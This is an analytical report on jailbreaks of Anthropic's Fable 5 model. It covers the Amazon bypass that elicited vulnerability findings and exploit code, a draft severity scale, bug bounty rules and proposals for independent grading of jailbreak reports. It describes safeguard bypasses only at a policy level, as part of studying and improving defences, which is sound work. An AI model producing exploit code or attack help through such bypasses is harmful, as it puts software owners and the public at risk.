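### What the two sides agreed on

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that they had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code and had described a handful of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, found through what was essentially a request for routine security work on a specific codebase.

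The dispute was about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that eight other models, including ones as small as Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It concluded that the technique had given Amazon nothing specific to Mythos-class models, and that a few defensive tasks had got through a filter it had deliberately set too strict.

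That argument is strong for the results in Amazon's report but weaker for the technique, because Amazon's researchers tried it on only some software. Suppose they had found ten vulnerabilities, a random sample of those the technique could reveal. Even if weaker models can find all ten, up to 26% of the rest might still be beyond them, by the same calculation that applies to ten failed attacks in a jailbreak challenge. Somebody would have to run the technique on harder targets to see whether it ever reached Mythos's full ability. Anthropic said it had examined the evidence with Amazon and the government, but it published only its conclusion.

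The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the finding as a borderline case. Anthropic later listed what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, and it included exploit development among the high-risk activities it expected to block for everyone. It also wrote that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and made no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. By that list, the safeguards should have blocked the code, even if failing to do so was harmless.

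Sacks's charge that Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to assess. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. CNAS wrote that the directive came after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". These accounts are compatible if Anthropic knew of the finding and thought it too trivial to act on, a triage decision that an official might call a refusal.

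Anthropic's own warnings had also made its position harder to defend. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* pointed out that the company had spent months warning about the dangers of models in this class, and now had to argue that products already on sale could do the same things.

### Why "no universal jailbreak" did not settle the argument

The Amazon finding did not refute what Anthropic had said about universal jailbreaks. In a footnote at launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". This is much stricter than the definition in its January paper on classifiers, which required a technique to work consistently on most of a set of test questions. An attack could unlock three-quarters of everything Fable 5 should refuse and still not meet the new definition. Amazon's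 technique, from the descriptions available, unlocked much less than that.

But a jailbreak's breadth matters less for hacking than for weapons, where a novice needs help at every stage. An attacker looking for software vulnerabilities can repeat the same kind of request for many programs, so a jailbreak that unlocks only that task can still expose many targets. If it yielded a useful vulnerability in only 2% of programs, an attacker who tried 1,000 programs would still expect to find 20.

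Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but it had not set a limit on what such a jailbreak might yield. The closest it came was the system card's conclusion that Fable 5 gave no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic based this conclusion on tests in which the classifiers consistently intervened and Opus 4.8 took over. Once Amazon had shown that the classifiers did not always intervene, the conclusion needed new support, which Anthropic supplied only afterwards with its comparison of other models. If Anthropic had included a threshold for narrow jailbreaks in its robustness claim, both sides would have had something to check on 12 June.

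The government's response evidently didn't depend on whether a jailbreak was universal either. In April 2026, according to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work, but GPT-5.5 faced no export controls. The government may have worried more about Fable 5 because the model behind its safeguards was much better at hacking. OpenAI may also have responded to AISI's finding in a way that satisfied officials. Anthropic protested that no developer could release a new model if narrow jailbreaks were grounds for a recall. The treatment of GPT-5.5 suggests that the government had no general rule.

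### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It added that the remaining cases might yield information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence about variations or new techniques. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also began its account of the changes with this classifier.

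After the repair, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually large "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block in order to catch more of the harmful ones. At launch the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and many users complained.

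Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that Amazon's technique had bypassed. In that case, either the government saw no conflict between calling the safeguards strong and ordering the model's withdrawal, or different parts of the government disagreed.

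Alongside better relations, and possibly in return for them, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell the agencies about significant jailbreaks, let them test its fixes, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

### The draft severity scale

Software security has a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, but AI developers had none for jailbreaks. Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including the company whose finding started the dispute.

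The scale runs from CJS-0, which Anthropic calls "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Four scores determine the level.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
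| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

An assessor first scores capability gain. If that is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. That level is a minimum, which the assessor may raise, for example if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't repair the weakness soon.

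Adding scores may look like an odd way to combine risks that multiply each other, but Anthropic intends every level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple of risk, adding points is the same as multiplying the risks:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

If the scores are read as logarithms of factors that multiply together, a breadth score of zero means a factor of one, since a technique that works on a single vulnerability still works. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should make the whole product zero, but a sum of logarithms can't express this because zero has no logarithm. A separate rule covers this case by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only in spirit, so the formula is more useful for understanding the design than for predicting particular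 scores.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used in a huge number of programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers.

In two of Anthropic's three scenarios, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and it finds Log4Shell, which no other tool or model can find. The capability gain is large because the attacker can now break into a huge number of computers whose owners don't know how to prevent it. In the other scenario, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

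This makes sense for a team deciding what to repair urgently. It is a less suitable measure of how well safeguards work, because a jailbreak's severity can fall without any improvement in them. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with whatever is widely available, including its own older models and its competitors' models. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 count as less severe. Each developer could truthfully say that its own failures add nothing to what people can already get elsewhere, while the overall danger rises.

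Under the scale, the dispute over Amazon's finding would depend on the score for capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, that score was zero and the finding was CJS-0. If someone showed that the technique could reveal even one class of vulnerability that other models miss, the other axes would count too. Anthropic had played down the technique as little more than an ordinary request, and an attack that simple would score high for ease of weaponization.

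Discoverability has a similar quirk. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the maximum if someone posts it on social media. The posted jailbreak is more dangerous, but this scoring also means that a confidentiality agreement lowers a jailbreak's official severity, at least until someone else finds the same technique.

### Who applies the scale

The draft names nobody to settle disagreements over a score. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to new jailbreaks, so in practice it will rate failures of its own product. It promised to begin mitigating jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed their severity, and to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The ban on lowering a computed level offers some protection against a developer playing down a bad result, but the developer can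 still give low scores on the axes. Capability gain is the easiest axis to understate because an assessor has to compare many other models on the same task to score it properly, and whoever runs that comparison chooses the models and the prompts.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variations, test it on models from across the industry, rate it and decide when to make it public. CNAS also proposes four rating axes of its own. Universality, "unlocks" and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, through long agentic work. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth, although AISI's progress from single exchanges to agentic tasks was among the most worrying results before Fable 5's launch.

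With a government assessor, developers would no longer grade themselves, but in June the government had just ordered a model withdrawn without publishing its evidence. It could also be tempted to exaggerate a finding against a company it was in conflict with. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use, and Anthropic was challenging that label in court, as The Hacker News noted.

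Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft scale but would prefer an independent clearinghouse. It would rate reports against a common rubric, tell every affected developer and the relevant agencies at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks were found in each model and how long repairs took. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated repairs between software companies and the people who find flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to that centre. The tool depends on developers choosing to take part.

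### An open channel without pay

Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone may submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same technique to any other developer it affects. Anthropic's confidential biology bounty forbids almost all of this but pays up to $35,000, while the cyber programme pays nothing.

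Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in openness better than the danger does, since Anthropic badly needed to show a credible process for cyber jailbreaks after the suspension. There may also be a better reason, which is that software companies can patch a vulnerability once they know about it, so publication helps defenders in a way that publishing a weapon recipe doesn't. That would justify more openness about cyber jailbreaks even without outside pressure.

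The lack of payment is harder to justify. Anthropic itself has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, finders may sell jailbreaks on a black market. A working cyber jailbreak of a model like Fable 5 could be worth a lot to criminals, so the people most likely to use an unpaid channel are those who care about credit or safety. An unpaid channel also provides no minimum price of the kind Schechter described, so an absence of reports may only mean that nobody wanted to work for free.

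Unlike participants in the biology bounty, someone who finds a jailbreak and disagrees with Anthropic's CJS-0 rating can eventually publish their case for other specialists to judge.

### Claims of jailbreaks since the launch

Like Amazon, Pliny the Liberator, who had argued with Anthropic over its 2025 demo, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that it was not a real jailbreak. On 12 June, Anthropic said that every potential jailbreak people had disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings with no help specific to Mythos. Later that month, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. He was using "jailbreak" in its everyday sense, which covers any forbidden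 output, while Anthropic was asking whether the output was dangerous. Neither side could show the other to be wrong because there was no agreed judge.

As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it had placed every jailbreak reported by then in its mildest category.

OpenAI's models have faced similar claims. By early August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had written that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. They did not say how many tasks it covered or who had confirmed it, so it is not comparable with the AISI result on GPT-5.5, where a government laboratory did the testing. They also mentioned research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

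Independent testing has since become less certain for Anthropic's most capable models. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had tested Mythos 5 before its release, even though Anthropic restricted both models to selected organisations. AISI's early progress against Fable 5 had also given the clearest warning of what the bounty had missed.

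## Evidence or publicity: comparing the rules and the announcements

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited a bug bounty that had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a term Anthropic had defined itself. Critics regard such programmes mainly as publicity. Defenders reply that developers have also published unflattering results. Each programme's rules and its organiser's later announcements give some basis for deciding between these views.

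### The case that they are publicity

A developer that invites attacks on its own model usually chooses the model version, the forbidden questions, the length of the contest, the prize and the judge. Afterwards it decides how much to publish. It can pick questions on which its classifiers do well, close the contest before attackers have learned enough to succeed, or offer too little money to attract the best attackers. Each choice may have an innocent reason, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it does.

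The developer also gets good news to report whatever happens, which makes the test poor evidence about the model. If nobody wins, the developer can announce that its safeguards survived thousands of hours of attack. If somebody wins, it can thank them for making the model safer, much as HackerOne said that the findings from Anthropic's 2025 demo had helped strengthen Claude.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this objection in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on its Bing chatbot and the 2023 event at DEF CON. All six exercises turned up risky behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release a model. The organisers published examples of it in only three cases, and nobody disclosed the full cost. The researchers often could not tell whether anyone had fixed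 the problems. They warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", and that using it to answer every safety concern "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

Feffer and colleagues also saw a structural problem, because a company's own testers are unlikely to recommend blocking a release, while outside testers who might recommend it have no power to block one. But they could study only what companies had disclosed, and none of their six cases was a bounty for universal jailbreaks. In every case, red teaming had also found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They objected to companies and regulators claiming too much for red teaming.

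Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that no feasible amount of testing can guarantee that a language model is safe, because testers can try only a small sample of the possible inputs and any conclusion about the rest is a prediction. They also say that the public and regulators accept safety claims because companies visibly follow a routine of testing and repair, even though these methods can't support a guarantee. Their argument about testing is a strong objection to a promise of safety, but a weaker one to a claim that finding a universal jailbreak takes skilled people at least 30 hours, because that claim can be true of a system with many undiscovered flaws. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder.

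However, limited claims can lose their qualifications when other people repeat them. In June 2026, CNAS wrote that Anthropic's methods had first achieved zero universal jailbreaks that January, after more than 1,700 hours of attack. Anthropic's prototype had already survived over 3,000 hours without one in 2024. The January result also included an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions, although CNAS did mention that people had still found narrower jailbreaks. CNAS was advising the US government on how to handle jailbreaks, and Feffer and colleagues had worried most about regulators being reassured.

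### The case that they are evidence

Developers have published several results that were unfavorable to them. Anthropic announced that entrants had beaten its 2025 demo, and paid two who had won neither prize. It also disclosed that the prototype in its first bounty refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. Anthropic's own model card described AISI's rapid progress against Fable 5, and CNAS based its account on that description.

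These admissions are not equally good evidence of candour. Anthropic probably could not have kept the winners' success in the demo quiet, because hundreds of people took part. Its footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* about outside experts' universal jailbreaks is better evidence, because few people would otherwise have known about them.

Findings have also led to changes, such as Fable 5's new classifier and OLMo's corrected model card. The questions are also kept secret for safety, because a public list of questions about biological weapons, with a rubric for good answers, would show a novice which knowledge matters most.

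A company that cared only about appearances could have avoided the risk by offering no bounty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no channel for reporting flaws, only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities, and jailbreaks were among the problems companies most often excluded. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, compared seven of them and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. Critics can challenge Anthropic's figures because the company published them, but they have nothing similar to examine from DeepSeek or xAI, for which the comparison listed no bounty of any kind.

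A company that wants publicity can still produce evidence. Its motives matter little if the test could have had a bad result and the public would have heard about that result.

### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Who chose the target | Who graded | Effort reported | Could participants publish? | Was it the deployed system? | What the organiser announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | Developers | Independent judges | Conversations and messages | Unclear | Some were research models | Pooled success rates, with no developer identified |
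| DEF CON 32, 2024 | Organisers and the Allen Institute | Allen Institute and its safety partner | Participants and reports | Unclear | Open model in a special setup | Flaws in OLMo and its documentation |
| Anthropic's first universal jailbreak bounty, 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Estimated hours | Unclear | No, a prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic's public demo, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hours and chats | Unclear | No, a demo version | Four complete runs, one universal jailbreak |
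| Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No | Unclear | New classifiers on an older model | A "small number" of jailbreaks, all fixable |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, 2025 | Gray Swan and developers | Automated graders and AISI staff | Attempts | After all prizes were awarded | Some models were not yet on sale | Every model broken, seven of 22 at first unnamed |
| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, results 2026 | Gray Swan and developers | Software and a language model | Attempts | After all prizes were awarded | Most ran without their reasoning mode | Success rates for 13 named models |
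| Anthropic's continuing bounty, from May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Attempts, and hours for the newest system | Only with consent | Yes, for the newest system | No universal jailbreak of the newest system |
| OpenAI's biology bounties, from July 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No | No | Yes, in products OpenAI chose | No outcomes on the bounty pages |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | Hours | Unclear | Unclear | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |

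No outsider is known to have graded a bounty on weapons knowledge. Outsiders did grade the contests that covered many companies' models, but those contests mostly tested other behaviour. The developers who accepted outside grading also had some protection at first, because the organisers kept some or all of their results anonymous.

Anthropic's continuing bounty and OpenAI's biology bounties are the clearest cases in which people attacked a system that customers were using, so these tests matter most to users. They also have the strictest known limits on what participants may publish, so outsiders know the least about them.

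Anthropic reported the hours of effort both for its null results and for the demo that somebody beat. The exception is the private bounty of May 2025, for which it published neither the hours nor the exact number of jailbreaks. One gap proves little, but it is what we would expect if the publicity objection were right, because testers had found jailbreaks and the public had not been watching.

OpenAI's silence about the results is harder to explain under either view. A company that held bounties for publicity would presumably announce every null result. Perhaps attackers won, or perhaps OpenAI uses the bounties only to find weaknesses and sees no benefit in discussing the outcome. Either way, the bounties give the public no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are strong.

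### What would tell evidence from publicity

Selective reporting can weaken a true announcement. Suppose strong safeguards have a 90% chance of surviving a bounty and weak ones have a 30% chance. If the developer publishes every result, one null result triples the odds that the safeguards are strong. Now suppose it runs three independent bounties and announces only that one of them ended without a winner. The chance that it will have a null result to announce is:

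strong safeguards: 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999

weak safeguards: 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The announcement now multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. Readers can't tell which calculation applies unless the developer lists each bounty when it opens and promises to report the result. OpenAI announces its bounties in advance, so outsiders can at least see which results haven't been reported. Anthropic announced its August 2024, February 2025 and May 2025 tests in advance and reported on all three, though only vaguely on the last.

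Organizers also have to fix the definition of success before the attacks begin. Anthropic did this for its public demo, and OpenAI states its threshold in advance too. But neither company publishes the rubric for its current biology questions. Anthropic also made its definition of a universal jailbreak stricter between January and June 2026, so its two claims to have seen none rely on different definitions.

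*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. It cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for quantitative tests. Yet Anthropic's announcements feature the number of hours and attempts, which look like measurements.

A developer could get outside grading without handing over every report by letting independent experts recheck a random sample of the submissions it rejected. If they examined 60 and agreed with every rejection, the 3/n rule would put the share of wrongful rejections below 5%. Gray Swan's agent challenge came closest to outside grading, since AISI's staff reviewed every appeal by hand. Anthropic rechecked grades in its own demo, but nobody outside the company is known to have audited a weapons bounty in this way.

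A repair also needs a new test, because it may block only the reported version of an attack. The person who found the flaw should try to get around the repair, and so should people who have never seen the original attack. Anthropic has come closer to this than any other developer. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, but the public knows about that testing only from Anthropic's summary.

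Feffer and colleagues suggest that any published account should at least state what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the developer ran. Anthropic's paper on its 2024 bounty covers all four, but OpenAI's bounty pages cover none for the completed rounds.

### A common form for reporting flaws

Better contest rules would not help someone who finds a jailbreak outside a contest. To address this problem, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

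The main objection to a broad scope is the work of sorting through the reports, such as the large number of single-prompt jailbreaks at DEF CON 32. Kucenko and colleagues list false reports and the effort of checking claims among the main difficulties of bias bounties, and jailbreak reports are at least as hard to check. A company that accepts every report may take longer to notice an important one.

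In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that puts part of the plan into practice. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' systems could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone with a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models had to find and fill in each company's form separately.

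FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required fields and up to 30 in its longest version. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the later questions. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to the developers, government agencies and public databases they choose. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default.

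Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions on flaws the researchers had already found. The designers have not yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. They warn that attackers could target a system that gathers information about unrepaired flaws.

Sending a report of a weapons jailbreak to more recipients raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 18% with 20. FLARE-AI's form diverts reports about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, but Longpre and colleagues describe no similar step for weapons instructions. FLARE-AI also can't release anyone from a non-disclosure agreement, and it doesn't pay for reports or rate them, so it would do little to show whether a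 developer had graded its own bounty fairly.

Longpre and colleagues, who favour outside review, cite DEF CON 32 as proof that structured outside testing is feasible, and refer to its "independent adjudication panel". They evidently use "independent" loosely, because according to McGregor and colleagues, the panel that assessed the reports came from OLMo's developer and its safety partner.

### Narrower secrecy and public rubrics

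Barton-Cooper and Gleave would change the bounties themselves by narrowing the non-disclosure agreement. Participants could warn governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was repaired or a reasonable period had passed. This would do more than the other proposals to expose selective reporting, because a participant could contradict a company that accepted a jailbreak and then announced that none had been found.

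However, even a general description can help attackers, because they learn which kind of attack works and so where to look. The waiting period may also end before the developer has found a full fix. A fixed list of publishable facts, such as the number of questions answered and the hours spent, would reduce the danger and still let outsiders check the announcement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies. Participants could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such case in its published statistics, so the public could see if it often downgraded jailbreaks.

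A biology rubric detailed enough to settle disputes may also reveal which parts of an answer a weapon-maker needs. Participants may learn to satisfy the rubric rather than extract usable instructions, as many did in Anthropic's first bounty. Publishing the scoring thresholds and retired questions instead would be safer, but outsiders could then check the grading only indirectly.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons and payments. This would carry little risk for attacks on AI agents, where the developer can describe the damage without repeating the method. Rejected weapons jailbreaks are riskier to publish, since one that almost worked may need only a small change to succeed.

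Anthropic and OpenAI both now run year-round bounties for biology, open only to people they accept. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want permanent channels to also cover cyberattacks and other serious harms. A permanent channel is better than a short contest for finding and repairing flaws, but worse for measuring robustness. A developer that wants to do both would have to freeze one version from time to time and test it separately.

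### An independent clearinghouse

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would rate reports and pass them on, so developers would no longer decide whether their own safeguards had failed. The clearinghouse would also check who its contributors were, give developers a limited time to make repairs before finders published, and pay finders from a fund supplied by the developers.

The clearinghouse would need many specialists. If 1,000 reports arrived each month and each took two hours to check, the work would occupy about 12 people full-time, and the most serious reports would need experts in biology or chemistry. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Because developers would pay for it, it would face the same conflict of interest that Gray Swan already has. Gleave's organisation,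 FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments and could gain from more demand for outside testing, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it.

The clearinghouse's statistics for each model could also mislead. If people find ten jailbreaks in 10,000 hours on a popular model and one in 100 hours on an obscure model, the popular model has ten times as many jailbreaks but only a tenth as many per hour. The clearinghouse would have to collect figures on hours spent, including from people who found nothing and had no reason to file a report.

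CNAS would give much of this work to government agencies, which would also meet with developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Agencies can protect secrets and don't depend on developers for money. But they would decide what to make public, so officials might learn about failures that customers never hear about.

The industry has so far agreed on less than either proposal asks. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of a shared framework for rating jailbreaks in November 2026. The framework should make ratings from different companies easier to compare, but it covers safeguards against cyberattacks and not biological weapons, and a common scale does not by itself stop developers from grading their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had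 wanted a standard that no single company controlled, and an industry body's framework may meet that condition even if its members control it together.

### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute instead has a panel of outside experts grade the developers. This requires little from developers and no access to dangerous material, and it can embarrass a company that does nothing. The institute's July 2025 comparison made it easy to see that six of the seven companies had no jailbreak bounties. Such comparisons go out of date quickly, however, and OpenAI announced its first biology bounty that same month.

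The grades are also too broad to show whether a particular robustness claim is sound. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The C+ meant uneven testing and little outside input. But the three companies that received it differ sharply in whether they pay for jailbreaks and how much they publish about the results, so a reader can't use their identical grades to decide whether to believe a null result from one of them.
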